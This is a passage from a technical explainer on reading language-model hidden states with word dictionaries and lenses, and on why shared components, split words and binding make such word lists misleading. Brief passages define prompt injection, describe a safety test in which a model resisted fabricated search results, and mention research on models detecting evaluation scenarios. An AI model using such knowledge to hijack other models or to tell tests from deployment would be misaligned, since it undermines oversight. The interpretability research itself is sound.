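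One possible explanation is that the dictionary is inaccurate, and its vector for "I" includes features shared by pronouns in general. The other is that the middle layers don't store meanings that correspond to single words. For example, the state at "like" might record only that the subject is a pronoun, in which case several words would match it. A small example with invented numbers shows how each explanation would affect the scores.

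### A component that four pronouns share

Suppose the vectors of "I", "We", "my" and "it" each combine a direction *g*, which all four share, with a direction $w_i$ of their own:

$$v_i = 0.8\,g + 0.6\,w_i$$

All these directions have length one and are perpendicular to each other, so each pronoun's vector also has length one, and any two pronoun vectors have a cosine of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The vector for "red" is perpendicular to all the pronoun vectors.

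If a state contains "I" at a strength of 0.5 and "red" at 0.3, the two words get those same scores. But three pronouns that aren't in the state each score 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.32 because they overlap with "I", so they rank above "red".

If we know *g*, we can remove it from the state and the dictionary vectors, then rescale the dictionary vectors to length one. The absent pronouns then score zero, and "I" and "red" both score 0.3. "I" scores lower than before because part of its vector was the shared component. A step of pursuit also works, and in this example it keeps the correct strengths. It picks "I", subtracts 0.5 times its original vector, and leaves "red" at 0.3 and the other pronouns at zero.

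Now suppose the state contains the shared component at 0.5 and no particular pronoun. All four pronouns score 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Pursuit has no basis for choosing between them, so it might list "I" at 0.4, which looks like a clean result. If it later adds the other pronouns, it splits the strength between them, giving 0.24 each with two, 0.18 with three and 0.14 with four. Fitting all four together with non-negative strengths gives the same final answer. By symmetry they all get the same strength *a*, which has to reproduce the score of 0.4:

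$$a\,(1 + 3\times 0.64) = 0.4, \qquad a \approx 0.14$$

The decomposition now lists four weak pronouns, although none of them is there.

### Which score patterns are informative

The table compares several states. Each also contains "red" at 0.3, so "red" scores 0.30 in every row.

| Pronoun content of the state | Score of "I" | Score of "We", "my" and "it" |
|---|---|---|
| "I" at 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
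| Shared component at 0.25 and "I" at 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Shared component at 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| All four pronouns at 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| "us" at 0.63, with "us" missing from the dictionary | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The size of a pronoun's score says little about whether that pronoun is in the state. The gap between the pronouns is more useful, because the shared component raises all their scores equally and cancels when one subtracts. If "We" is absent, the strength of "I" is

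$$a_{\text{I}} = \frac{s_{\text{I}} - s_{\text{We}}}{1 - 0.64}$$

where $s_{\text{I}}$ and $s_{\text{We}}$ are the two scores. This gives 0.5 for the first row and 0.3 for the second, although "I" scores 0.50 in both.

In a space with 4,096 dimensions, unrelated content would typically shift the gap between two such pronouns by about 0.013 by chance. A gap of twice that size corresponds to a strength of about 0.07, so a pronoun with a lower strength would be hard to detect even in this idealised example.

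The last three rows have identical scores, so no method that uses only these scores can tell them apart. The quality of the fit differs, but nobody would notice the difference in practice. Four weak pronouns fit their state exactly, while the shared component leaves about 3% of the squared length of a length-one state unexplained. Word lists usually leave most of a real state unexplained, so another 3% would not stand out. The "us" case is easier, because "us" would score 0.63 if it were added to the dictionary, well above the others.

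In the actual reading at "like", the pronouns had similar scores, which looks more like the lower rows than the first one. "I" alone could produce this pattern only if the dictionary vectors of the four pronouns had cosines close to 1. Computing those cosines would quickly check the first explanation. If they are moderate, the state probably contains something the pronouns share.

### Why related words have similar vectors

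In Llama 2 7B's input dictionary, words with similar meanings have large inner products, and part of speech also affects the inner product. The adjectives "round", "sharp", "long" and "short" have larger inner products with each other than average pairs of words do. Adjectives that describe the same property have even larger ones, including opposites such as "long" and "short" or "male" and "female". A word list can therefore show a word's antonym in its place as easily as a synonym.

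Related words in the input dictionary are typically 65 to 80 degrees apart, with cosines of 0.42 to 0.17. These overlaps are smaller than the one in the example. Even with a cosine of 0.42, "I" at 0.5 would give "We" only 0.21, less than "red" at 0.3. If overlap alone explains the confusion, the pronouns must be closer together in the middle dictionary than related words usually are in the input dictionary.

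The first layers may make the vectors of these words more similar. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) finds that a transformer's first layer sharply rotates the hidden states away from the current token's vector and towards predictions of the next token. If so, words that usually precede the same words should have similar vectors after the second layer, which is where the dictionary gets its vectors. "I" and "We" can both precede "have" or "would", but "my" usually precedes a noun or an adjective. This could explain why "I" resembles "We", but it doesn't explain well why "I" resembles "my".

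Some of the similarity between word vectors comes from word frequency rather than meaning. Mu and Viswanath (2018), as described in *Kronecker Embeddings*, found that all the word vectors in a model share a dominant mean direction and a few other strong directions, which encode how frequent a word is. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) measured how far each token's input vector lies from the average of all of them. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, frequent tokens lay closer to the average, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance. The pattern was much weaker in EuroBERT, a family of models that attend to both earlier and later tokens.

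Frequency alone doesn't explain why pronouns in particular scored so highly in the reading at "ball". Pronouns are among the most frequent words in English, and a shared frequency component could make them look alike, but it would do the same for "the", "to", "is", "a" and "of". Those five words were also among the 28 candidates, yet at most two of them can be among the eight words shown, because "I", "We", "my", "it", "red" and "ball" take up six of the places.

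Models differ greatly in how similar all their word vectors are to one another. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) found that word vectors are spread unevenly over directions in both BERT and Llama. *Kronecker Embeddings* compared six recent models and found that this unevenness was about 60 times greater in GPT-OSS-120B than in the next most uneven model. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) cites earlier work in which the average cosine between hidden states approached 1 in the upper layers of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. A cosine of 0.64 between two pronouns would mean little in such a layer. One has to compare it with the cosines between unrelated words in the same layer and model.

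The Jacobian lens can make an existing overlap larger, because it amplifies some of the channels described in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* more than others. Suppose two pronouns have a cosine of 0.3 in the output dictionary, all of it from one shared direction, and the Jacobian amplifies that direction three times as much as the rest. Inner products square this factor, so the cosine of their lens vectors is

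$$\frac{9\times 0.3}{9\times 0.3 + 0.7} \approx 0.79$$

So two words that are easy to distinguish in the last layer can have very similar lens vectors in a middle layer.

### Grammatical components

The second explanation requires hidden states to contain something that several words share without containing any one of those words. Grammatical properties are good candidates, and the best evidence is about number (singular or plural).

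Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, trained sparse autoencoders on the hidden states of Pythia-70M, a very small model. They found that some of the features the autoencoders learned, each a single direction in the hidden states, represent the plural. When they removed these features from the states at plural subject nouns, the model produced singular verbs. The features for singular nouns and verbs were less effective. They conclude that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the absence of that mark.

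If pronouns work the same way, "We" would share a plural component with "they" and plural nouns, while "I" would have no matching singular component. The state at a verb with a plural subject could then match "We" even if the subject is "children". But the experiment covers only grammatical number in nouns, in one small model. Grammatical person, which distinguishes "I" from "you" and "it", may work differently.

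Gurnee and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 uses grammatical properties even when their names are largely absent from its word lists. When they gave the model a text that required a plural continuation and asked it only to predict the next word, its answer fitted the plural, but the name of the property hardly appeared in the lists. When they asked it to name the property, the name appeared at several positions. In another experiment, they detected tense with a probe that excluded the lens vectors. A past-tense sentence raised the probe's value by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the lens's list.

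A state that contains "pronoun" as a grammatical property therefore needn't have the word "pronoun" near the top of its list. With a dictionary of single words, its best matches might be the most typical pronouns.

A single component can produce a list of near-synonyms. For example, Gurnee and colleagues examined an autoencoder feature for numerical limits and ranges, which activates in phrases such as "strictly positive". Reading this feature's direction with the Jacobian lens gives "limits", "Limit", "lím" and "limit". The list alone doesn't show that these words come from a single direction.

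Some confusions may instead reflect uncertainty in the model. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to silently count the characters in each line of a text, the lens showed "forty" after a line of 40 characters, along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". The number words could have overlapping vectors, or the model could have only a rough estimate of the length. If the estimate is rough, the neighbouring numbers are useful information, and removing them would make the list less accurate.

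### Eighty animals or one category

The clearest evidence that related words appear together comes from the experiment mentioned in the previous section, in which Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 read lists of 80 words. One list began with "shark". After that word alone, the lens showed "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean", almost none of which had occurred. After eight animals, animal words dominated the readout, whether or not they had already appeared in the list.

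The same happened with lists from four categories. Nearly all 80 words soon reached the top 25 in some readable layer, including words the model hadn't read yet. With unrelated words, the number in the top 25 stayed at about six as the list went on, because words dropped out soon after the model had read them. The main results didn't depend on using 25 as the cutoff.

When a list of eight animals continued with colours, colour words dominated the readout after a single colour and displaced most of the animals. In lists made of four blocks of 20 words, each category appeared at the start of its block, stayed until the next block began, and then disappeared within a few words. Individual words also lasted much longer than in the unrelated lists. They therefore disappeared because a new category arrived, not because a certain number of words had followed them.

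A top-25 list can hold at most 25 words, so nearly 80 can be present only because different words rank highly in different layers. Pooling the layers also raises the count for unrelated words, from one or two in a single layer to six. Gurnee and colleagues take this to mean that the model can store different concepts in different layers. But pooling also gives each word more chances to enter the top 25 by luck, so the pooled count may be too high.

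The researchers conclude that the model represents the category rather than 80 separate animals. The unread words are strong evidence for this, because the model can't retain words it hasn't read. A high count in a category list is therefore a poor measure of how many of its words the model retains. A fairer measure would compare the words it has read with equally typical members it hasn't read yet.

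Yan and colleagues interpret such lists somewhat differently. They describe the lens's readout as an expectation over the words the model may produce, which includes both immediate next tokens and important concepts. When a text starts a list with "shark", other animals are likely to follow, so "whale" may appear in the readout because the model is likely to produce it. The effect of switching to colours fits this account too, since more colours become likely after the first one. A text that makes the category clear but further members unlikely, such as a list that has just ended, could distinguish between the two accounts.

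On either account, the number of words in a readout depends on the method and isn't a count of the concepts in the state. Suppose that 80 animal words overlap in the same way as the four pronouns, and that a state of length one contains their shared component at 0.5. Each word then scores 0.4, far above the noise floor of 0.065, so a readout based on individual scores would list all 80. Fitting all 80 together gives each a strength of 0.008, far below the floor, so that readout would list none. A pursuit that stops once no remaining word scores above 0.065 would list three animals, chosen arbitrarily.

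The experiment makes the second explanation of the pronoun confusion more plausible, but it isn't direct evidence because it used a different model and a different method. Its lens finds words the model may go on to output, while the middle dictionary is used to find states like those that single words produce.

### What the remedies remove

Subtracting the average of all dictionary vectors removes what all words share, but it barely reduces a component *g* that only pronouns share. If four of the 528 words in the first middle dictionary contain *g* at 0.8, the average contains it at only 0.006, so subtracting the average leaves the pronouns' cosines almost unchanged.

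One can instead subtract the average of the pronoun vectors from each pronoun's vector. In the state with "I" at 0.5 and "red" at 0.3, "red" then ranks first with 0.30 and "I" second with 0.26. The absent pronouns score −0.09 because the average of the four vectors contains a quarter of each pronoun's own part. But every pronoun now scores zero in a state that contains only the shared component. The subtraction removes the evidence that the state relates to pronouns, which may be exactly what the model has stored there.

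Mu and Viswanath's method subtracts the overall average and then removes the few directions along which the vectors vary most, so nobody has to define families by hand. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* objects that this discards information and requires choosing how many directions to remove for each model. If "animal" or "plural" is one of those directions, the method removes it along with the frequency component.

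*Whitening* reduces the influence of strong directions without deleting them. It rescales the space so that the data vary equally in every direction. Suppose that hidden states vary four times as much along *g* as along each pronoun's own direction. Whitening divides the shared part of each pronoun by four relative to the rest, from 0.8 to 0.2, and the cosine between two pronouns falls from 0.64 to

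$$\frac{0.2^2}{0.2^2 + 0.6^2} = 0.10$$

Whitening also amplifies directions in which the hidden states hardly vary, and these may contain mostly noise. It needs a lot of data because the covariance matrix for 4,096 dimensions has 8.4 million distinct entries. The 528 vectors of the first middle dictionary can vary in at most 527 directions, so one would have to estimate the matrix from many more hidden states or add a ridge term, which limits the amplification. After whitening, a squared score no longer gives a word's share of the original state, and the noise floor has to be measured again.

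*Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reviews work in which spreading vectors more evenly across directions improved judgements of similarity but didn't necessarily improve clustering, the task of sorting items into groups. This would make sense if the strong directions help keep a group's vectors close together.

The template lens combines mean subtraction with whitening, so its results give some idea of how well the two work in practice. Gurnee and colleagues found that a small set of words still ranked near the top in a large share of transcripts where they weren't relevant. They removed these words from the vocabulary, which worked, but they acknowledge that this isn't a principled solution. It also prevents the lens from showing those words in texts where they are relevant.

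Sparse decomposition handles the state with a real "I" correctly. But when the state contains only a shared component, it reports one arbitrary pronoun without showing that three others fit equally well. Deleting the chosen word from the dictionary and running the decomposition again is a way to check for this. In the example, if "I" was really there, the best remaining pronoun reaches only 0.32 instead of 0.5. Another pronoun fits just as well, at 0.4, if the state contained only the shared component.

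Another approach is to group related words from the start. The simplest groups contain only different forms of one word. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) sorts tokens into "buckets" for the Jacobian lens. One bucket contains only "evaluation" with a space before it, a second adds the form without the space, and a third also adds the capitalised form. Each has a counterpart of the same size for "deployment". Gurnee and colleagues used a much broader group of 28 tokens, from "fake" and "simulation" to fragments such as "hypoth", as signs that the model recognised a scenario as artificial.

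Total scores are comparable only between families of equal size, because a larger family gets a higher total for the same content. Even within a single family, the total can't show whether any member is present. The four pronouns total 1.46 when "I" is in the state at 0.5, but 1.60 when the state contains only the shared component at 0.5.

A more informative option is to add a vector for the whole family to the dictionary, such as the average of its members scaled to length one. In the example, this vector scores 0.47 for the state with only the shared component, while the individual pronouns score 0.40. For the state with "I", it scores 0.43 and "I" scores 0.50. Pursuit would then choose the family in the first case and the word in the second. But someone has to decide on the families beforehand, and grouping words by cosine similarity would put "long" and "short" together.

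*Minimal pairs*, prompts that differ in a single word, can separate the two explanations without a list of families. For example, the state at "ball" in "We like the red ball" can be subtracted from the state at "ball" in "I like the red ball". If each state contains its own pronoun at 0.5, the difference scores 0.18 for "I", −0.18 for "We" and zero for "my" and "it". If both states contain only the shared component, every score is zero. Replacing the pronoun with a noun, as in "Children like the red ball", tests whether that component is there at all. If the "I" state contains only the shared component and the "Children" state lacks it, their difference would score 0.4 for all four pronouns.

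However, subtracting one prompt's state from the other's removes everything the two prompts have in common, including "red". Changing one word can also change more than one property. "I" and "We" differ in number as well as identity, so the difference between their states might reflect only a plural component. The difference also can't show which word has the extra component, because adding something to "We" and removing it from "I" give the same result. Solinsky and Pakhomov could conclude that the plural is the marked form because they removed the plural and singular features separately and compared the effects on the verb.

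## Why a hidden state may not correspond to single words

A list of single words is a poor description of content such as "plural" or "pronoun." How common such content is depends on what the middle layers do. If each hidden state is a draft of the next-word prediction, words are the right units and the dictionaries only need to become more accurate. But if the middle layers work with other units, even an accurate dictionary will give misleading lists.

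### Hidden states as predictions in progress

The model uses its last hidden state only to score the tokens in its vocabulary, so that state is a prediction. Each layer adds to the state without replacing it, so the earlier states can be seen as rougher versions of the same prediction. The strong form of this view is that a middle state is in effect a distribution over the vocabulary, and the weak form is that it contains such a distribution along with other things.

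Most of the evidence comes from the logit lens. When GPT-2 processes the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the lens's output settles quickly on easy continuations, such as "Dursley" after "Mr.", and spreads the probability over many words when the continuation is hard to guess. At one "the", the top words include "same", "first", "only" and "youngest", all of which could come next. After the first layer, the lens usually no longer returns the input word. GPT-2 uses the same dictionary for input and output, so the lens would return the input word if that word still dominated the state.

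Further evidence comes from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In about 200 examples from GPT-2, a single direction accounted for roughly 88% of the variation among the states of the 12 layers. Reading that direction with the output dictionary gave the model's final prediction about 77% of the time.

This result is weaker than it looks, because hidden states usually get longer with depth. Suppose eleven states have length 1, the last has length 10, and all twelve are perpendicular. One direction, almost exactly that of the last state, then accounts for about 90% of the variation. The analysis would return the final prediction even though no earlier state resembled it. Scaling all the states to length 1 first would make the test fairer.

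*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggests that words might have a special role because a language model can only act by producing tokens, so it may be convenient to keep intermediate results in a form close to the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues also measured how strongly the next feed-forward block responds to a vector along a given direction, compared with random directions. In the readable layers of Sonnet 4.5, the response to Jacobian lens vectors rose to about ten times the random level. The response to directions that single units of the preceding feed-forward block add to the state stayed near the random level. This supports the weak form of the view, because later layers seem unusually sensitive to word directions.

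The strong form is true in a sense that makes it useless. *Do Llamas Work in English?* notes that the output dictionary of Llama 2 spans the whole space of hidden states. If $s = W_U h$ is the list of all 32,000 scores, one can therefore recover the state exactly:

$$h = (W_U^\top W_U)^{-1} W_U^\top s$$

A hidden state's word scores contain everything in the state, but the same would be true if the state were random numbers. Describing a state in words is therefore useful only if the few highest-scoring words describe what the model has stored.

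### Words made of several tokens

Llama 2 splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". A dictionary with one vector per token has no entry for the whole word, although the model may well represent the word as one unit.

*From Tokens to Words* (2024) tested this on Llama 2 7B, starting with whether the model distinguishes words from nonsense. The study used 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and created nonwords by shuffling the tokens, with endings such as "ing" kept at the end. It then classified the hidden state at the last token of each item as word or nonword, using its four nearest neighbours in a labelled set. Accuracy was close to chance in the first layers and peaked at 89% in layer 13. At the second-to-last token it reached only 61%, so the signal depends on the word being complete.

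To find out which word a state represents, the researchers used Patchscopes, which has the model put its own hidden state into words. They gave the model the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)" and replaced the input vector for X with the state from the word's last token. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote the correct word 64% of the time. Most words first became decodable after three to five layers, and some needed up to 15. For 22.6% of the words, the method failed at every layer.

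The researchers suggest the model may have no single representation of these words. But the test could also miss a representation that exists, because it inserts a state from a later layer where an input vector would normally go, and the model then has to spell out the word from that state.

A success is ambiguous too, because a state that contains only the three pieces might be enough for the model to repeat "unhappiness". The test with artificially split words is more convincing. When the model received words in pieces, such as "cats" as "ca" and "ts", the original word was the closest entry in the input dictionary in more than 80% of cases by layer 15, and in at least one layer for 93.2% of words. With misspelled words, the closest entry was the correctly spelled word at most about 40% of the time.

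The whole-word vector seems to come mainly from the feed-forward blocks. In the first two or three layers, the last piece of a two-token word attends strongly to the first piece, and this attention then falls by up to 90%. After that, some feed-forward blocks add a vector that matches the whole word. The researchers split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed only these additions, which occurred in about 5% of layers. The share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of additions chosen at random had little or no effect.

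With country names split in two, the model named the right capital 88% of the time. Removing the matching additions lowered this to 41%, while removing random ones instead lowered it to 74%. Some of the loss is therefore general damage, but most is specific to the missing word.

### What happens to the pieces

Even if the last token's state represents a whole name, the name's individual tokens can become harder to recover from that state. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) reports this erasure effect, described in the first section, at the last token of names such as "Star Wars" and of words such as "intermittent". Around layer 10, both the current token and the earlier ones became harder for linear probes to recover.

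The best layers in the Patchscopes test, 5 to 7, come before this erasure, so the model may still have had access to the pieces. The split-word test peaked around layer 15, after the erasure, so it is better evidence for a whole-word representation.

Because of this erasure, a word list can also fail completely at the last token of a long word. The word's individual tokens have become hard to decode from the hidden state, and the dictionary has no vector for the whole word. Any words in the list appear because they resemble the missing word or are likely to come next.

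The researchers used the effect to search text for other sequences that the model treats as units. In Llama 3 8B, whose vocabulary is four times as large, the results included phrases such as "tl;dr" and "ugly workaround". The high-scoring sequences were plausible units, but the method found only a small share of the multi-token words. Erasure is therefore not a reliable sign that a word has its own representation. A linear probe can also fail when the information is still there in a form it can't use.

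Adding vectors for whole words to the dictionary would solve part of the problem. The single-word recipe extends easily to these words. For example, the vector for "unhappiness" would be the state saved at "appiness" when the word is run directly after the start token. *From Tokens to Words* did something similar for the input and output dictionaries. It took the earliest state that Patchscopes could decode, mapped it into each dictionary with a matrix fitted on ordinary tokens, and refined the new entries in a short training run that left the model unchanged.

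On Wikipedia text, the model correctly predicted the new tokens 17.1% of the time, compared with 7.1% when their vectors started as the average of the pieces' vectors. On Arabic text, where the tokenizer splits words more often, the figures were 40.2% and 11.7%. Accuracy over all tokens barely changed. So a whole-word state contains more than its pieces do, at least for the words that Patchscopes can decode. The evidence comes from four models of 6 to 8 billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024, which behaved similarly.

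### Concepts that take more than one word

Larger vocabularies reduce the number of split words, but many concepts have no one-word name. A *prompt injection*, for example, is an instruction that someone hides in a document or web page to hijack a model that reads it. In a safety test, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results and ignored them. At a position inside those results, the Jacobian lens showed "fake", "injection", "false", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison". A reader who knows the term can combine "prompt" and "injection", but the lens doesn't indicate that they form a single concept.

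The lens has no vector for a phrase of several tokens because the output dictionary has no row for it. Gurnee and colleagues describe ways to derive similar vectors for multi-token words and phrases, and suspect that these methods can be improved. The template lens could in principle produce such vectors too, since it only needs passages that lead up to the phrase.

Chance matches would be a small problem for a dictionary with many phrases. Adding a million phrases to Llama 2's 32,000 tokens would raise the noise floor from 0.065 to only about 0.077. Overlapping vectors would be a bigger problem. "Prompt injection" would probably have a vector close to those of "prompt", "injection" and many related phrases, so the confusion among pronouns would recur on a larger scale.

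Other concepts may spread over so many words that none of them stands out. Gurnee and colleagues think this partly explains why some of their interventions failed. Country names matched the hidden states well, and swapping one country's lens vector for another's usually changed the model's answer accordingly. Number words matched poorly, and swapping their vectors rarely worked. The model may process small numbers without using word-like vectors, or it may use vectors that differ from those the lens assigns to number words.

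### Content about earlier and later tokens

A state also contains information about tokens at other positions. In Llama 2 7B, single-token words attend to the preceding token most strongly in the first layers, though less than the last piece of a split word does. This could be how information about "I" enters the state at "like". *From Tokens to Words* cites the erasure study as showing that the model still retains information about preceding tokens when it processes single-token words.

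Information about later tokens is harder to explain if middle states are drafts of the next word. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how much a single hidden state in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, reveals about the tokens after the next one. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York City". They tested whether the state at "in", from which the model predicts "New", also contains information about "York".

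Pal and colleagues compared several methods of predicting a later token from a hidden state. Two used linear maps to predict the token directly. The others *transplanted* the state, inserting it in the same layer at the end of an unrelated prompt such as "Tell me something about" and letting the model continue. In the most successful version, the unrelated prompt consisted of ten vectors, which they trained separately for each layer to extract as much information as possible from the state.

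With the trained prompt, the model's second token matched the original text about 48% of the time. Accuracy was highest at layer 14, in the middle of the network. Guessing from counts of adjacent tokens was right 20.1% of the time, and an ordinary prompt did no better. The linear maps reached about 25% at layer 14. Accuracy was no higher on multi-token names than on other text, so the result doesn't depend on a few memorised names.

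The second token was easiest to recover from the middle layers, while the immediate next token was easiest to recover from the last layer. The middle layers therefore contain information about the second token that the last layer has partly lost, so their states are not just rougher versions of the final one.

The 48% may overstate how often the state contains the second token, because Pal and colleagues gave the model the correct first token. After "New", a general hint about an American city might be enough to produce "York". They also tested only places where the model had predicted the next token correctly, which probably made the task easier. The linear maps' low scores are a reason for caution about word lists, since any dictionary reading is also linear. But the linear maps weren't given the first token, so the gap between 25% and 48% isn't due only to how the methods read the state.

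More recent results support the idea that middle states represent words the model will use later. In one example from Gurnee and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 completes a rhyme after the line "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the Jacobian lens shows "fight", and the model goes on to write "Prepared to face the coming fight". A single word describes the content of this state well, but it is the last word of the line rather than the next word. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the vector for "fight" with the one for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead, so the plan had also affected the word before the rhyme.

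### English words or concepts close to English

About 90% of Llama 2's training text was English. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) asked whether the model internally translates other languages into English. In one task, the prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations and ended with a fifth French word to translate. In two others, the model had to repeat a word or fill a gap in a sentence. The researchers chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so they could read the probability of either version directly. They also tested German, French and Russian.

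They used the logit lens because the tuned lens would decode earlier layers straight to the final answer. In all three sizes of the model, translation typically followed the same order as the earlier "fleur" example, with English before Chinese. In the 70-billion-parameter model, which has 80 layers, the lens's predictions during translation were spread almost evenly over the vocabulary until about layer 40. The English word was then the most likely until layer 70, and the Chinese word was the most likely in the last ten layers.

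The researchers prefer the explanation that Llama 2's middle layers represent a concept that isn't a word in any language, over the more obvious one that the model works in English and translates at the end. In their account, after so much English training, the concept's vector lies closer to the English word than to the Chinese one. A dictionary can only return words, so it returns the closest, much as a shared pronoun component can make "I" appear in a list.

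Their main evidence is *token energy*, which measures how much a state overlaps with the output dictionary as a whole:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{mean of }\cos^2(h, u_t)\text{ over all tokens } t}{\text{mean of }\cos^2(u_t, u_{t'})\text{ over all pairs of tokens}}$$

A typical token has an energy of about 1. The states' energy stayed near 0.2 until layer 70 and then rose to 0.3, just as the Chinese words became dominant. The researchers conclude that most of a middle state lies in directions that don't affect the immediate prediction, and that the model can use these directions for context, the target language and other information.

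Comparing an energy of 0.2 with that of typical tokens exaggerates how low it is. Tokens cluster together and a random direction falls outside the clusters, so it also has an energy below 1. In this model's 8,192 dimensions, a random direction would score 0.2 if the cosine between two tokens typically had a magnitude of about 0.055, which is plausible for a real dictionary. Low energy therefore shows that the output dictionary misses much of the state, but not that the rest contains concepts. The researchers acknowledge that they know little about the structure of this "concept space".

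Tokenization may also make the states look more English than they are. In the repetition task, English came first for most languages, but Chinese rose at the same time as English or faster. Every Chinese word had its own token, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. If the Russian word for a concept is split into several tokens and the English word is a single token, a state equally close to both languages is easier to match to the English word.

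In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues found a similar pattern in Sonnet 4.5 using the Jacobian lens. They asked the model in Chinese for the opposite of "small". The lens showed the Chinese answer, the English words "big" and "bigger", and the word "Chinese". When they replaced the vectors for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long". They take this to mean that the model in some sense "thinks in English" in its middle layers.

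The experiment shows that the model uses the direction the lens labels "big" when it answers in Chinese, but not whether that direction represents an English word or a concept shared by both languages. A shared concept could promote "big" in English contexts and its translation in Chinese ones, and the lens would still label it "big" if most of the texts used to build the lens were English. Replacing the vector would have the same effect under either explanation.

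Ambiguous English words could provide a better test. French and Chinese each have separate words for a river bank and a financial bank. If the model passed through the English word alone when translating from French to Chinese, it should sometimes choose the wrong Chinese word. If it never did, that would favour the concept account, though the state might instead contain the English word with enough context to resolve the ambiguity.

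### Content that has no name

Models keep track of some things that people wouldn't normally put into words. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to continue passages with lines of limited length. It broke its lines at about the right place, so it must have had information about their length. But in one such passage, the Jacobian lens produced no numbers at any position in the prompt.

The numbers appeared when the question required them. When asked how long the lines were, the model answered "46", and the lens showed numbers at 20 positions. When asked what letter the number starts with, the model answered "F", and numbers appeared at more positions, although the model never had to state one. Swapping the vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed these answers to "65" and "S" but didn't move the line breaks. The results were similar across eleven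 passages.

The model can therefore store a line's length in a form that the lens doesn't decode as a number, and convert it to a number when an answer requires one. Similarly, in the previous section, the name of the plural appeared in the lens mainly when the answer required it. An empty list can thus mean that the model is using the information without having put it into words.

Sparse autoencoders give an idea of how common content that doesn't correspond to single words is, because their training doesn't tie their features to words. In Sonnet 4.5, only a small fraction of the features pointed in directions close to the Jacobian lens vectors. Most of the others encoded low-level syntax and bookkeeping. This fits the finding that lens vectors account for at most 10% more of the states' variance than random directions do.

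To rank features by how word-like they are, Gurnee and colleagues used *excess kurtosis*, which measures how strongly the lens's scores concentrate on a few words:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{mean of }(s_t-\bar s)^4}{\big(\text{mean of }(s_t-\bar s)^2\big)^2} - 3$$

Here $\bar s$ is the average score. κ is zero when the scores follow a bell curve. With 32,000 tokens, one word scoring 20 standard deviations above the rest raises κ to about 4.8.

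The feed-forward blocks responded most strongly to the features with the highest kurtosis, and they responded to the bottom half about as weakly as to random directions. In the first readable layer, they responded even more strongly to the top 1% of features than to the lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that these features are closer to the units the model uses, because a feature doesn't have to match a single token.

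The small fraction of features that are word-like depends on how the autoencoder divides up the states. An autoencoder that splits syntax into finer categories would have more syntactic features, which would lower that fraction. Kurtosis also favours single words over groups. A feature that raises 80 animal names by 5 standard deviations each has a kurtosis of only about 1, although its squared scores add up to five times those of a single word raised by 20 standard deviations. A clear and easily named category can therefore score as less word-like than a feature for one rare word.

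## What an unordered list leaves out

Even if everything in a hidden state had a one-word name, a list of those names would not show how the words belong together. "Red ball, blue cube" and "blue ball, red cube" describe different scenes, but both give the list "red", "blue", "ball", "cube". The list omits which colour goes with which object. Researchers call this kind of information *binding*.

### Why a sum loses the pairs

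Suppose a state is a plain sum of word vectors, all with the same strength. The order of addition makes no difference, so

$$v_{\text{red}}+v_{\text{ball}}+v_{\text{blue}}+v_{\text{cube}} \;=\; v_{\text{blue}}+v_{\text{ball}}+v_{\text{red}}+v_{\text{cube}}$$

The two scenes give exactly the same vector, and later layers produce identical outputs from identical states. A model or decoder that had only this state could do no better than guess the colour of the ball. A larger dictionary or a better search algorithm wouldn't help, because the sum doesn't preserve the pairs.

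A model could indicate which words belong together by storing them at the same strength, such as "red" and "ball" at 0.6 and "blue" and "cube" at 0.3. But a word's strength may also depend on how recent or relevant it is, so matching strengths would be an unreliable sign that two words belong together.

### How a model can keep the pairs apart

A transformer has a state at every position, so it doesn't have to put everything into one sum. It could store "red" in the state at "ball" and "blue" in the state at "cube". Separate word lists for the two positions would then show which color belongs to which object, if each state contained only the words for its own object. That may not be the case, because attention can bring "red", "ball" and "blue" into the state at "cube".

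A model could also mark the members of a pair with a tag, a vector that doesn't stand for any word. It would add $b_1$ to the states at "red" and "ball" and $b_2$ to the states at "blue" and "cube". The ball's colour would then be the colour with the same tag as "ball". A word dictionary has no entries for the tags, so they end up in the remainder. These tags work only if the words are at separate positions. If the model added all four words and their tags together in one state, both scenes would give the same sum, the four word vectors plus $2b_1 + 2b_2$.

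Keeping the pairs apart within a single state requires different directions for different roles. Let a matrix $A$ turn word vectors into the directions for the first object, and $B$ into those for the second:

$$h = A\,(v_{\text{red}}+v_{\text{ball}}) + B\,(v_{\text{blue}}+v_{\text{cube}})$$

Exchanging the colours changes this state by $(A-B)(v_{\text{blue}}-v_{\text{red}})$, which isn't zero as long as the two matrices treat the colours differently. The original dictionary may miss all four words, because $A$ and $B$ can turn their vectors in other directions. Finding the words would then require a dictionary for each role. For Llama 2, two dictionaries would together have 64,000 vectors and raise the noise floor only from 0.065 to about 0.068, so the hard part is finding the matrices.

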